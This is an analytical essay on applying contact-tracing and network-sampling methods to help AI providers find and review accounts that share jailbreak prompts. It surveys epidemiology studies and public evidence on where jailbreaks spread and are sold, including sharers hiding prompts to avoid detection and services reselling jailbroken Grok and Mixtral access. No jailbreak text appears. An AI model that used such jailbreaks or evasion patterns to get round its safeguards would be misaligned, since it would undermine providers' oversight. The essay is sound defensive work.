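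The highest-degree rule did much worse when the contact map was incomplete. When it immunised 10% of the population, the average outbreak reached about 4% of people with a complete map and 24% with four fifths of the people missing from it. Versions of the acquaintance rule did better only once somewhere between 50% and 80% of people were missing, or between 40% and 80% in networks with more or fewer closed triangles of contacts.

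Arithmetic partly explains this. Immunising 10% of 1,000 people means choosing 100. With a complete map, the campaign can choose the 100 best-connected people. With 80% missing, it has only 200 people to choose from and must take half of them. Most of those it takes are not hubs, and four fifths of the real hubs are not on the list. A campaign that immunises only 5% chooses 50 of the 200 and can be more selective, which fits the finding that the highest-degree rule kept its lead for longer in smaller campaigns.

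Missing people also distort the count of ties, so somebody with 20 contacts appears to have about four. This seems to matter less, because when Rosenblatt and colleagues tried a version of the highest-degree rule that used the visible people's true number of contacts, the acquaintance rule eventually outperformed that too.

The acquaintance rule stays effective when the list is incomplete because people on the list can name people who aren't. In the versions that overtook the competing rule, health workers knew all the contacts of anyone they asked and could immunise whoever was named. One version also added the named people to the list of those to ask. On some networks, that version did slightly better when more people were missing from the list at the start, probably because the people it discovered tended to be hubs. But when people could name only others already on the list, the acquaintance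 rule never caught up with the competing rule.

That last version looks most like an AI provider's position. If a user's most important contact has an account only with another company, the provider can't see or review that account. A provider's limited knowledge therefore doesn't by itself make the acquaintance rule suitable. The simulations also hid people at random, whereas the people who trade the best jailbreaks may be unusually good at hiding.

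### The cost of asking

Mapping the contact network reduces the number of doses a vaccination campaign needs, but the mapping also costs money. Holme and Litvak (2017), in *Cost-efficient vaccination protocols for network epidemiology*, took the number of cases a campaign prevents and subtracted the costs of vaccinating and questioning people, both measured relative to the cost of one case to society. They tried this on artificial networks and eight real ones, including records of sexual contacts and of people wearing proximity sensors in a hospital, in a school and at a conference.

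On most of the networks, the acquaintance rule gave the best value when asking was expensive and vaccinating was cheap. (The abstract states the opposite, but the results and discussion agree on this.) The rule needs only one question per dose but wastes some doses on people with few ties, which is a sensible trade-off if doses are cheap. When doses are expensive and questions are cheap, asking more questions gives better value. One method that did well in that case was to take a random sample of people, find out whom they know, and then check how many ties the most promising of these people really have. Neither the random rule nor the highest-degree rule ever gave the best value.

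In the invented population of 10,000, the acquaintance rule took 761 questions and 630 doses to stop the disease. The highest-degree rule took only 262 doses but would have required asking all 10,000 people a question, and the random rule took 5,119 doses and no questions. The acquaintance rule is the cheapest of the three if a dose costs between about one-sixth and 25 times as much as a question.

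For an AI provider, a deep review corresponds to a dose, and looking up an account's ties corresponds to a question. If a review takes half an hour, a provider with the same pattern of ties should map everyone when a lookup takes less than 72 seconds of a reviewer's time (one twenty-fifth of the review), and use the acquaintance rule when it takes more. An automatic search would presumably take much less, while a person comparing two accounts by eye would need longer. The exact threshold depends on invented numbers, but deep review takes a lot of time by definition, and Holme and Litvak found the acquaintance rule to be poor value when treatment is expensive.

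### Friends and encounters

Health workers ask people to name a friend, but people also catch diseases from strangers on the bus. *Limits of Friendship Networks in Predicting Epidemic Risk* (Coviello, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2015) examined how much this matters, using two networks built from data on the review site Yelp. The first links users who declared one another as friends on the site. The second links users who reviewed the same business on the same day. This is a rough stand-in for a meeting, since one might have had breakfast there and the other dinner.

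The friendship and encounter networks overlapped little. Of the 72,786 users with at least one friend and one encounter, only 13% had a friend who was also among their encounters. The researchers started simulated infections from the same user in each network and compared who became infected. The friendship network predicted poorly who would catch a disease that spread through encounters. A version of the encounter network that ignored dates predicted infections better, so the friendship network's poor predictions were mainly due to whom it connected, not to its lack of timing.

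Anyone choosing people by their ties should use the ties along which the disease or misuse spreads. A provider that linked accounts by shared employer or payment card would be relying on ties along which jailbreaks may never spread, and the most sociable person in an office is not necessarily the one who shares them.

However, Coviello and colleagues also found that immunising random friends of random users contained outbreaks much better than immunising users at random, even though the disease spread through encounters. It did only slightly worse than an ideal rule that immunised the people whom users would later meet. This is probably because users with many friends also tended to have many encounters (the correlation was 0.34), so the friend lists led to well-connected people even though they rarely led to the people a given user would meet.

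Predicting who will receive a jailbreak next therefore requires data on the ties through which jailbreaks spread. Another kind of tie may be enough for finding hubs if the same people are hubs in both networks, but a provider can't assume this is true of the ties it can see.

### Tracing back to the source

Backward tracing starts from a confirmed case and looks for the person who infected them, whereas forward tracing looks for the people they might have infected. *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2020) showed that the source of a case is even more likely to be a hub than a random contact is, so backward tracing is a stronger way to find hubs once there are confirmed cases.

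Two effects combine to produce this. Someone with k ties has k chances to catch the disease, as in the earlier formula for φ(k). Once infected, that person has k − 1 other contacts to infect, and any one of them could be the case from which the tracers start. Early in an outbreak, if degrees at the two ends of a tie are unrelated, the chance that the source has k ties is

k(k − 1)P(k) ÷ (sum of k(k − 1)P(k) over all values of k).

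For large k this grows roughly as k² × P(k), while the chance for a random contact grows only as k × P(k). In the invented population, hubs were 5% of people and 51% of random contacts. Putting the same numbers into this formula gives

(0.05 × 40 × 39) ÷ (0.05 × 40 × 39 + 0.95 × 2 × 1) = 78 ÷ 79.9,

so the source of a case would be a hub about 98% of the time.

Tracers often can't tell who infected whom. Kojaku and colleagues suggest collecting the contacts of many cases and isolating the people who come up most often, since someone who infected ten people should appear on ten lists. Tracers are also especially likely to find large gatherings, because a gathering with many guests is more likely to include an infected one and produces more cases that lead back to it. A chat group that jailbreak users kept mentioning would stand out in the same way.

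In simulations on an artificial network of 250,000 people with large hubs, this kind of tracing reduced the peak of the epidemic by more than 70% if tracers could find at least half of each case's contacts. Other simulations used contacts between 567 university students, recorded by their phones, which included no very large hubs. Isolating only the detected cases lowered the peak by about 15%, and adding tracing lowered it by about 50%.

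Those reductions are probably too large. Juul and Strogatz (2022), in *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, accept the formula but object to how the simulations used it. Kojaku and colleagues ran each epidemic to its end, then removed everyone whose infection could be traced to an isolated person. In a real epidemic, many of those people would have caught the disease from someone else. When Juul and Strogatz simulated the tracing and the epidemic together, each isolation prevented one or two infections, compared with about 20 in the original work.

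Backward tracing also no longer clearly outperformed forward tracing. It did slightly better for a disease that is equally infectious throughout, but slightly worse for one resembling COVID-19, which is most infectious around the time symptoms begin, presumably because the source of a case has done most of their infecting by the time tracers reach them. In another comparison, isolating only detected cases prevented 1.72 infections per isolation, compared with 1.54 when contacts were traced as well, so contact tracing is not always the better use of a limited budget.

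The person who first shared a jailbreak may likewise have finished sharing it by the time a provider finds them. Knowing who wrote it would still help a provider that wants to see the next jailbreak early.

Unlike the acquaintance rule, backward tracing needs confirmed cases. This is a drawback for a health service preparing for a disease that hasn't arrived. It is a much smaller one for an AI provider, because automatic screening flags suspicious accounts every day and reviewers can start from those.

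## Field studies of named friends: flu, hashtags and health advice

The vaccination results so far all come from simulated epidemics, some of which used real contact data. Researchers working with real people have mostly used named contacts for other purposes, either to detect early that something is spreading or to spread useful advice. The early-warning studies are relevant to a provider that wants to discover new jailbreaks soon after they appear. The advice trials test whether named people pass things on to more people than randomly chosen people do.

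### Flu at Harvard

Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, tested whether named friends would catch flu before everyone else. They invited 1,300 randomly chosen Harvard undergraduates to take part in late 2009, and 396 agreed. Each could name up to three friends, and 425 of these friends also joined. Christakis and Fowler counted the 77 students who were in both groups as friends, which left 319 in the random group. This took some of the students most likely to be named out of the random group, so the gap between the groups is probably a little wider than the gap between friends and a truly random sample.

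To estimate how far ahead the friends were, Christakis and Fowler fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of students who had had flu by day t. With the signs arranged for easy reading, it is

P(t) = λ ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − a + bF)/s)).

Here λ is the share of people who eventually catch flu, a is the day by which half of the random group's eventual cases have occurred, and s describes how drawn out the epidemic is. F is 1 for a named friend and 0 for anyone else, so b is how many days the friends' curve is ahead of the random group's. Christakis and Fowler estimated b at 13.9 days from diagnoses by medical staff. They resampled the students many times and refitted the curve each time, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 9.9 to 16.6 days.

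That interval is probably too narrow. Medical staff diagnosed flu in 7.5% of the friends and 7.8% of the random group, according to the preprint, or only about 32 and 25 people. Redrawing students one by one also treats their infections as unrelated, although several friends could have caught flu at the same party in September. This method also can't show how much the lead would vary between outbreaks.

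The students also reported their symptoms by email twice a week. By this measure 32% of them had flu, four times as many as medical staff diagnosed, but the friends' lead was only 3.2 days. The fitted curves for the two measures also peak at different times, at about day 62 for diagnoses and day 122, the last day of the study, for self-reports.

Christakis and Fowler found that the diagnoses showed a significant lead by day 16 of the study, 46 days before the peak. However, they began recruiting students only on 23 October, day 53, so they reconstructed the early warning from medical records, and nobody could have acted on it at the time.

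Still, the friends tended to get flu sooner, although they were no more likely to get it in the end. Students who considered themselves popular did not get it sooner. Being named by someone else seems to provide information about a person's position in the social network that their own opinion of their popularity doesn't.

### Hashtags on Twitter

Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014) applied the same idea to information in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*. Their study is the closest test of the acquaintance rule on accounts that pass text to one another. They used six months of Twitter data from 2009, with 40 million users and 1.5 billion follows. They drew 50,000 users at random, chose a random account that each followed, and compared when the two groups first used popular hashtags, the keywords that mark a post's topic.

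They repeated this with five random samples. The followed accounts were earlier for 30 of the 32 most widespread hashtags. The average lead was 7.1 days, with a standard error of 1.1 days.

Part of that lead may come from posting more often rather than from hearing things first. The followed accounts posted 154 times each on average and the random accounts 55 times, and someone who posts three times as often will tend to use any given hashtag sooner by chance. To separate these effects, Garcia-Herranz and colleagues took 24 hashtags that had first appeared during the study and randomly shuffled the times of the posts, which kept each account's number of posts the same but removed any pattern of users copying one another. For about 65% of the hashtags, the real lead was larger than shuffling could explain. Frequent posting alone may explain the lead for the others.

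The lead also varied, from 20 days to a few hours or none. Lee and Jo describe a similar study of Twitter during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, in which the followed accounts were at most 26 hours ahead. A lead can't be longer than the spread, so monitoring can't give a week's notice of a jailbreak that spreads everywhere within two days.

When everyone hears of something from the same broadcast, followed accounts should have no head start except from posting more often. Garcia-Herranz and colleagues therefore suggest using the gap between the groups to tell whether something is spreading from user to user. Likewise, if most people copy a jailbreak from one public web page, well-connected users will not necessarily have it before anyone else.

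The followed accounts also more often used a hashtag after seeing it on Twitter, while the random accounts seemed more often to bring one in from elsewhere or make it up. The followed accounts were therefore more like Ana in the earlier group of six, who sees most of what circulates, than Farid, who writes the jailbreak.

Following is much easier to study than private sharing. A program can list the accounts that any Twitter user follows, and the posts are public and dated. An AI provider has no such record of jailbreaks sent in private chats. Millions of people can also follow an account whose owner has never heard of them, but nobody can swap prompts one to one with millions of partners. The number of ties therefore probably varies less among people who swap prompts, and if so, the acquaintance rule would help less.

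The hashtags in the main test were common, too. At least ten accounts in every random sample had used each of them, and Garcia-Herranz and colleagues note that most hashtags are too rare to study this way. Suppose 10,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users have a certain jailbreak. Among 50,000 random accounts, the expected number that have it is

50,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.4.

Watching contacts might find several times as many cases, but still only a handful, too few to compare the timing of two groups. A provider would have to recognise the jailbreak after seeing it once.

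### Bus passengers in Singapore

The Twitter and Harvard studies show that contacts can give earlier warning than random people, but not that contacts are the best people to watch. Sun, Axhausen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient detection of contagious outbreaks in massive metropolitan encounter networks*, compared contacts with the best-connected people in a whole city. They used a week of smart-card records to work out which of Singapore's nearly 3 million bus passengers had been on the same bus at the same time. The average passenger had about 239 encounters, and the average random contact had 442.

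They then simulated outbreaks on these encounters. The disease reached random contacts earlier than passengers in general, and reached the passengers with the most encounters earlier still. Watching the top 0.01%, fewer than 300 people, gave longer and more reliable warning than watching contacts did. Watching more contacts made the warning steadier but no earlier, because the extra people came from the same pool. With a map of the encounters, health officials could get earlier warning on average by narrowing the group to the biggest hubs, although chance played a larger part as the group shrank.

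That 0.01% is not far from the 0.03% of accounts that the hypothetical provider's 100 reviewers could cover in a year. Using a map also worked better in the French vaccination simulations when the budget was very small.

Passengers who travelled the most gave about as much warning as those with the most encounters. A bus company can count trips without working out who met whom, and an AI provider can count an account's messages without knowing any of its ties. The followed accounts on Twitter were also unusually busy, so monitoring the busiest accounts is an obvious alternative to the acquaintance rule. It might still do badly, because the heaviest users of a chatbot may be programmers who have never traded a jailbreak.

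Sun and colleagues advise great caution in applying their results to real epidemics. The disease they simulated spread only on buses, and they made it infectious two hours after exposure so that an outbreak could develop within their week of data.

### Advice about vaccines, salt and babies

People who hear things early don't necessarily pass them on, and a provider that wants to slow the spread of jailbreaks needs to find the people who share them. Trials that give people advice and measure how far it spreads are useful evidence on who passes things on.

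Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran a trial in 521 villages with low vaccination rates in Haryana, northern India (*Using Gossips to Spread Information*, 2018). In each village they recruited up to six people, sent them regular reminders about the monthly vaccination camps and encouraged them to tell others. When they chose these people at random, an average of 18.1 children came to each camp for at least one vaccine. The average was 4.9 higher when they chose the people other villagers most often named as good at spreading news, a 27% increase of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05).

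The interviewers asked who could get news to many people, not for the name of a friend, so the study did not test the acquaintance rule. In a 2017 draft, Banerjee and colleagues call their method "very distinct" from using the friendship paradox. It draws on what villagers know about one another, and can find people who are talkative as well as those with many ties. Choosing people whom villagers named as trusted brought in only 1.8 more children than choosing at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

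The same team had earlier tried the method in 213 villages in Karnataka, where they told a few households about a free prize draw and counted the households that phoned to enter. Villages averaged 8.1 calls when the team told random households and 11.7 when it told people named as good at spreading news, though that gap could also be chance (p = 0.19). Banerjee and colleagues left one village out of their main analysis because it produced 106 calls after one of the people they told put up posters. The posters reached far more people than word of mouth did in a typical village, which is a problem for any plan that relies on watching personal ties.

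Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022) tested the acquaintance rule in residential buildings in Mumbai in *Algorithms for seeding social networks*. They gave advice about iron-fortified salt, which helps prevent anaemia, to a fifth of the households in each building. In buildings where they advised random women, 9.1% of all households used a coupon for the salt, compared with 13.6% in buildings where they advised friends of random women.

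Only 1.7 of the 13.6 percentage points came from households that had received no advice, so little of this result came from friends spreading the advice. The other 11.9 points came from the advised women, which is more than the total in the buildings where Alexander and colleagues chose women at random. Most of the gain in coupon use therefore came from the friends being more willing to take the advice. Self-reported purchases suggest more spread. In the buildings where friends were advised, 21.1% of households reported buying the salt, and 8.4 of those 21.1 points came from households without advice. The figure was 12.7% in the buildings where women were chosen at random. But this gap was not statistically significant, and 6.7% of households reported buying the salt even in buildings where nobody had received advice.

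The largest trial of the rule took place in 176 isolated villages in Honduras. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, had health workers visit chosen households every month for 22 months to teach them about caring for mothers and babies. The share of households chosen varied by village from none to all. Airoldi and Christakis picked the households at random in some villages, and in others they picked a random contact of each randomly drawn household. They later measured 117 outcomes covering knowledge, attitudes and practices among all residents, visited or not.

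For 34 of the 117 outcomes, choosing contacts achieved the same result across the village with fewer households. The average saving was 7.4 percentage points of a village's households. Health workers did not always complete the visits. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only households that had received at least 15 of the 22 visits, contacts did better on 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.9 points. Among households not chosen for visits, which give the most direct measure of spread, the saving was about 1.5 points.

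These savings may be small partly because the teaching often failed with the people who received it, so they had nothing new to pass on. The teaching clearly changed only 33 of the 117 outcomes among the visited households. Choosing contacts did better on 12 of those 33, with an average saving of 12.3 points.

### When one exposure is not enough

Results may differ so much partly because the things being spread differ. One contact can be enough to pass on flu or a hashtag. But Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that people often take up costly, risky or unfamiliar behaviour only after several of their contacts have done so. They call this complex contagion.

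Advice spreads poorly from scattered starting points when people need to hear it from two contacts. Suppose health workers advise a random 1% of the invented population of 10,000. A person with two ties has about a 2% chance of having at least one advised contact, but only a 0.01% chance of having two. For a hub with 40 ties, the chances are about 33% for at least one and 6% for at least two. The advice will therefore hardly ever move beyond the hubs at first. Choosing random contacts of random people doesn't help much, because it scatters the starting points too.

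Alexander and colleagues tried to get round this by advising random women together with one friend each, while keeping the total number of advised households the same. Coupon use was 11.2%, lower than with friends alone, but about half of it came from households that had received no advice. Among women without advice, having one advised contact raised the chance of using a coupon by 1.3 percentage points. Having two raised it by 3.7 points if the contacts didn't know each other and by 6.8 points if they did. These estimates are imprecise (the last has a standard error of 3.2 points), but the pattern fits complex contagion.

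In Honduras, Airoldi and Christakis concluded that knowledge spread more easily than practices, and that teaching a larger share of the village helped practices more. Both findings also fit complex contagion. But choosing contacts beat random choice on 20 of 68 knowledge outcomes and 13 of 44 practices, almost the same proportion, so complex contagion can't explain all of the variation.

A jailbreak probably spreads more like a hashtag than like a new diet, because anyone who receives one can test it in a chatbot within seconds, without waiting for friends to vouch for it. People may need more encouragement to use it for fraud, but by then the prompt has already spread.

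### Matching a hub with more random people

If one exposure is enough, somebody who wants to spread information may not need to choose the first people to tell carefully. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, argue that picking a few more starting people at random can often do as well as finding the best ones. News that takes off reaches much the same large part of the network wherever it began, so only one of the starting people needs to set it off.

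The invented population, in which 95% of people have 2 ties and 5% have 40, can show how this works. Suppose that news passes along each tie with probability 0.1, as the disease did. Let u be the chance that a given tie doesn't lead to a large outbreak of the news. Either the news fails to cross the tie, or it crosses and then dies out along all the other ties of the person it reaches. Since 48.7% of tie-ends belong to people with 2 ties and 51.3% to hubs,

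u = 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.487 × u + 0.513 × u^39).

The solution is u ≈ 0.955, apart from u = 1, which would mean that news never takes off. News that starts with a person who has k ties takes off with probability 1 − u^k. This probability is about 84% for a hub and 9% for somebody with two ties, and it averages 13% for a random person and 47% for a random contact. It therefore takes 14 random people or three random contacts to match one hub's probability. News that takes off reaches about 1,260 people, whoever starts it.

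Telling 14 people may well be cheaper than finding a hub, but Banerjee and colleagues note that the argument holds only if news circulates without a time limit, a single exposure is enough and the number of starting people is large. They think none of these conditions is plausible in their villages.

The Haryana programme offers a rough check. In some villages it also sent text reminders to about 34 or 68 randomly chosen families who had already been to a camp, many more people than the six chosen to spread the word. 3ie (2020), a non-profit that funds evaluations of development programmes, reports a positive effect from the people named as good spreaders but calls the effects of the reminders "relatively disappointing". The comparison isn't clean, because the reminders were about each family's own child.

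The argument does not apply to stopping spread. Only one starting person has to succeed for an outbreak to begin, but preventing an outbreak requires breaking chains of infection throughout the network. In the invented population, prevention took 5,119 vaccinations under the random rule and 262 under the highest-degree rule. If the population were ten times larger, 14 random people would still be as effective as one hub at starting an outbreak, but preventing one would take nearly 49,000 more vaccinations under the random rule than under the highest-degree rule.

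The argument is more relevant to discovering jailbreaks, because a single sighting may be enough. In this model, the chance that a large outbreak eventually reaches a person is the same as the chance that one starting with that person takes off. Watching 14 random accounts would therefore give a provider about the same chance of eventually seeing a widely shared prompt as watching one hub. But the prompt would probably reach the hub sooner, and watching the 14 accounts would take 14 deep reviews instead of one.

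## How jailbreak prompts have spread since 2022

The acquaintance rule can find the people who supply jailbreaks only if users tend to get jailbreaks from people they know. Nobody has measured how often that happens. Researchers have recorded who posts jailbreaks in public and where, and security companies have described a trade in them. This evidence suggests that many users could get a jailbreak without knowing anyone who has one.

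### Who posted jailbreaks in 2023

*Do Anything Now* contains the most detailed count, though it covers ChatGPT's first year and is now mainly of historical interest. Its data are prompts that users posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six groups on the chat service Discord, three websites that collect prompts, and two open datasets. Going mostly by users' own labels, the paper counts 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts, posted by 803 accounts.

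Of these accounts, 632 (78.7%) posted a jailbreak only once, and the team concluded that most sharers were amateurs. But 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, posted jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active shared 36 over 250 days, in three Discord groups. Together the 28 accounts shared about 250 jailbreaks, or 18% of all the jailbreaks if no two accounts shared the same one. A provider hoping to see new jailbreaks early would want to monitor the people behind these accounts, but it cannot tell which of its customers they are.

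The data count each person's posts rather than their ties to other people, so the most frequent posters may not be hubs. Someone who posts once in a forum with 2.3 million members may reach far more people than someone who posts 36 times in small groups. The data also don't show who copied a jailbreak from whom. The 632 people who posted once might have written their own prompts or passed on something a friend had sent them.

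The data don't include people who only read the prompts. One of the Reddit forums existed purely for sharing jailbreaks and had about 13,500 members, but the team could collect jailbreaks from only 183 of them. It is not known what the other 98% or so did with the prompts they saw, including whether they forwarded any.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September onwards, the prompt-collection websites supplied at least three quarters each month. Jailbreaks had typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached these websites an average of 23 days later. However, some of the newer ones appeared on a website first, and a few kinds appeared on only one website.

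The team also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording. Judging by public sharing alone, more than 90% of the families were small and short-lived. On average, two accounts shared each of these in two places over 42 days. The few large families lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts in seven places.

Some jailbreak prompts may have spread slowly because people deliberately held them back. One family that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites in the study and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found comments in which members explicitly asked one another not to repost the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. These groups were fairly open, and the researchers had found them through a public directory, so the data would not include anyone more careful.

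### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies cover newer jailbreaks or take a different approach, but none tracks a prompt from one user to the next.

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly jailbreaks change. It concentrates on reusable jailbreaks, which work with almost any forbidden request and so are more worth sharing than those written for a single one. Much of its data came from one of the three websites in the 2023 count, where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted on them, and the most popular appeared at the top. It also used the data behind *Do Anything Now*, so the two studies are not independent.

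Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Most of the jailbreaks in circulation at the end of 2023 must therefore have resembled those from the beginning of the year, which suggests that people were mainly copying and adapting existing prompts. However, the study simulated usage rather than observing it, by drawing jailbreaks from the website at random each day in proportion to their votes. A prompt may keep its votes long after people have stopped using it, so the jailbreaks people actually used may have changed faster than those in the simulation.

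Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, collected 198 distinct jailbreaks and similar attacks between January and May 2025. They found 43% of them on Discord, 31% on Reddit, 18% on the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% on security forums. We can't tell from these figures whether jailbreak sharing has returned to Discord after the shift to websites, because they didn't monitor the prompt-collection websites. They also covered only public forums in English. They diagram a hypothetical jailbreak moving from platform to platform, but leave measuring such movements to future work.

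Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, used six public collections containing 2.2 million conversations between people and chatbots. They compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length and variety of vocabulary, and found that nearly all of the differences were negligible.

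User messages in the successful jailbreaks averaged 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), whereas the jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now* averaged 555. The two teams counted tokens differently, but a gap that wide suggests that most of the people in these conversations did not paste in prompts they had found online and probably improvised instead. If so, no contact supplied the jailbreak, and the acquaintance rule has nothing to trace.

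How far to trust this evidence depends on what counts as a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak when automatic scoring rated both the user's message and the reply as toxic. This includes conversations where someone swears at a chatbot and gets it to swear back, but misses those where someone politely obtains instructions for making a poison. The dated conversations they used to look for trends end in May 2024, and models have since become harder to jailbreak.

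People may get jailbreaks differently now that some models are harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model could still be jailbroken, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Someone facing seven hours of work has more reason to ask a friend, search the web or pay for a jailbreak than someone who can write one in 10 minutes. Sharing may therefore matter more now than it did in 2023, with fewer people writing jailbreaks and more people getting them from others.

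The broadest description for 2026 comes from Open Measures, a company that tracks activity on fringe websites. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises its findings. People discover jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord, sell them on the messaging app Telegram and promote them on X, formerly Twitter. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the Open Measures report, sees X as a gateway to the other platforms, but he told IT Brew that this was "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

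Open Measures has a commercial interest in its advice. Its *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* advises security teams to monitor six platforms, starting with Telegram, and mentions that all six are available through the company's product. Its account of Discord is consistent with *Do Anything Now* and *PrompTrend*, which the company had no part in. But describing what each platform is for does not show how many people get their jailbreaks there, which a provider would need to know.

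### Passing between acquaintances

The best evidence of people passing prompts within a group comes from GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology. It recorded sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws don't bind them, using X and Telegram to share prompts and links to chatbot conversations. They also worked together on getting the answers they wanted from chatbots, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

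Many of them seem to have wanted legal arguments rather than anything dangerous, but people trading jailbreaks could easily behave the same way. Splitting a subscription would complicate any plan based on ties between accounts. If four people use one login, the provider sees a single account, and a prompt passed among them creates no sharing tie. The reverse problem occurs when one person has several accounts.

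If jailbreaks do pass between acquaintances, is a random user's contact likely to be the source? It depends on whether the source means the person who supplied that user or the person who wrote the prompt. In the earlier group of six, Farid's jailbreak went to Ema, then to Ana, and from her to Ben, Chloe and Dev. Suppose the provider picks one of the six at random and then one of that person's contacts. Ben, Chloe and Dev have only one contact each, and she supplied them. Ema got the prompt from one of her two contacts, Ana from one of her four, and Farid from nobody. The chance that the contact supplied the prompt is

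(3 + ½ + ¼ + 0) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.63.

The contact is much less likely to be Farid. Only Ema can lead to him, and she does so half the time she is picked, so the chance is 1 in 12, or about 8%. Picking one of the six accounts at random would find him 17% of the time, twice as often. The acquaintance rule is good at finding people with many ties, so it tends to miss an author who shares with only one trusted friend.

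Some authors, unlike Farid, are very likely hubs too. The Discord user who shared 36 jailbreaks also refined them and actively discussed how jailbreaks work. The rule should find someone like that more often than chance would. The 2023 data cover only people who posted, so they can't show which kind of author is more common.

### Public posting

Jailbreak prompts posted publicly spread from one open source to many readers, without passing through a chain of personal ties. The websites that overtook Reddit and Discord in late 2023 work this way. A visitor can copy a prompt without the poster or any other visitor knowing.

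Something can become very popular without being passed from person to person, if many people copy it directly from one source. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) devised a way to measure the difference between these two kinds of spread. They draw a line from each person to everyone who got an item directly from them, count the steps between every pair of people, and take the average. If one person posts something and 1,022 others copy it directly, the average is just under 2, because any two of the people who copied it are two steps apart, through the person who posted it. If the first person instead tells two others, each of whom tells two more, and so on, reaching the same number of people takes nine rounds and the average is about 14.

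Goel and colleagues applied this measure to a billion instances of people sharing news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter. Some popular items spread through long chains, but the average number of steps was typically low, and it was no higher for items that reached more people. An item's popularity depended largely on the size of its biggest single broadcast. They didn't study jailbreaks, and Twitter, unlike a private chat group, is designed for broadcasting. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that whatever reaches thousands of people passed from friend to friend.

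A small calculation shows what this does to the comparison with disease. Suppose that 1,000 people copy a jailbreak from a public page, and that everyone who has it passes it on to 0.1 other people on average. The 1,000 pass it to 100, who pass it to 10, and so on, which gives a total of

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1,111.

The reproduction number here is 0.1. A disease with an R that low would die out after a case or two, yet more than 1,000 people have the jailbreak. If the provider prevented every exchange between users, the total would fall by only 111.

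In this example, 90% of the users got the jailbreak from a web page, so a random user's contact is unlikely to be the source, even if the two swap other prompts. If a provider could ask users where they found the jailbreak, most would name the page, which anyone can read without reviewing any accounts.

Academic research is another public source of jailbreaks, besides forums and prompt collections. Creo and colleagues suggest that it may be the only source of truly novel and highly complex jailbreaks, and they worry that one could spread rapidly once published. An academic who published one would reach every reader at once, probably without a sharing tie to any of them.

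### Sale

Selling jailbreaks has become a business. According to the security company ReliaQuest, criminals have put more effort into getting round the safeguards of commercial AI models than into building their own. It describes a market that includes jailbreak prompts for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, cut-price premium accounts, and subscriptions to unrestricted chatbots. *Do Anything Now* had already reported the beginnings of this in 2023, when users of the prompt-collection websites started to package a jailbreak and a model together as a service.

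Several of these services depend on other companies' models. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes two "uncensored" models advertised on BreachForums, a criminal forum. The security company Cato Networks found that one ran on Grok and the other on Mistral AI's Mixtral. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes a chatbot that is advertised to criminals, has a public page with five price levels and appears in Google searches. The security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, September 2026) describes another subscription service, which the security company Sophos found could generate malware.

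Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* counted 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in one month, more than twice as many as in the month before. Reddit had about 10,000 and Discord had fewer. These posts advertise many AI services besides jailbreaks, and the number of posts is a poor guide to the number of sellers and a worse one to the number of buyers. In a separate analysis, Flashpoint refers to "high-density spamming" on these channels, and a few automated accounts repeating the same advertisement could produce millions of posts.

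All of these companies sell security products or intelligence about criminals, so they benefit when the threat looks large. They also rely partly on sellers' claims about their own goods. Sophos acknowledges in a review of AI tools advertised underground that its researchers had not validated the advertised capabilities. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* rightly describes the jailbreaks for Claude models offered on a Telegram channel as "alleged". Some of these products presumably don't work, since sellers face little risk that a cheated buyer will go to the police. The findings about Grok and Mixtral are more reliable than the volume figures because they concern how particular services were built.

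A seller is the closest thing to a hub in this trade, because every customer is connected to the seller but not necessarily to other customers. If a provider picked a random buyer and found out who had supplied them, it would find the seller. The acquaintance rule would work best here, but that depends on what the seller sells.

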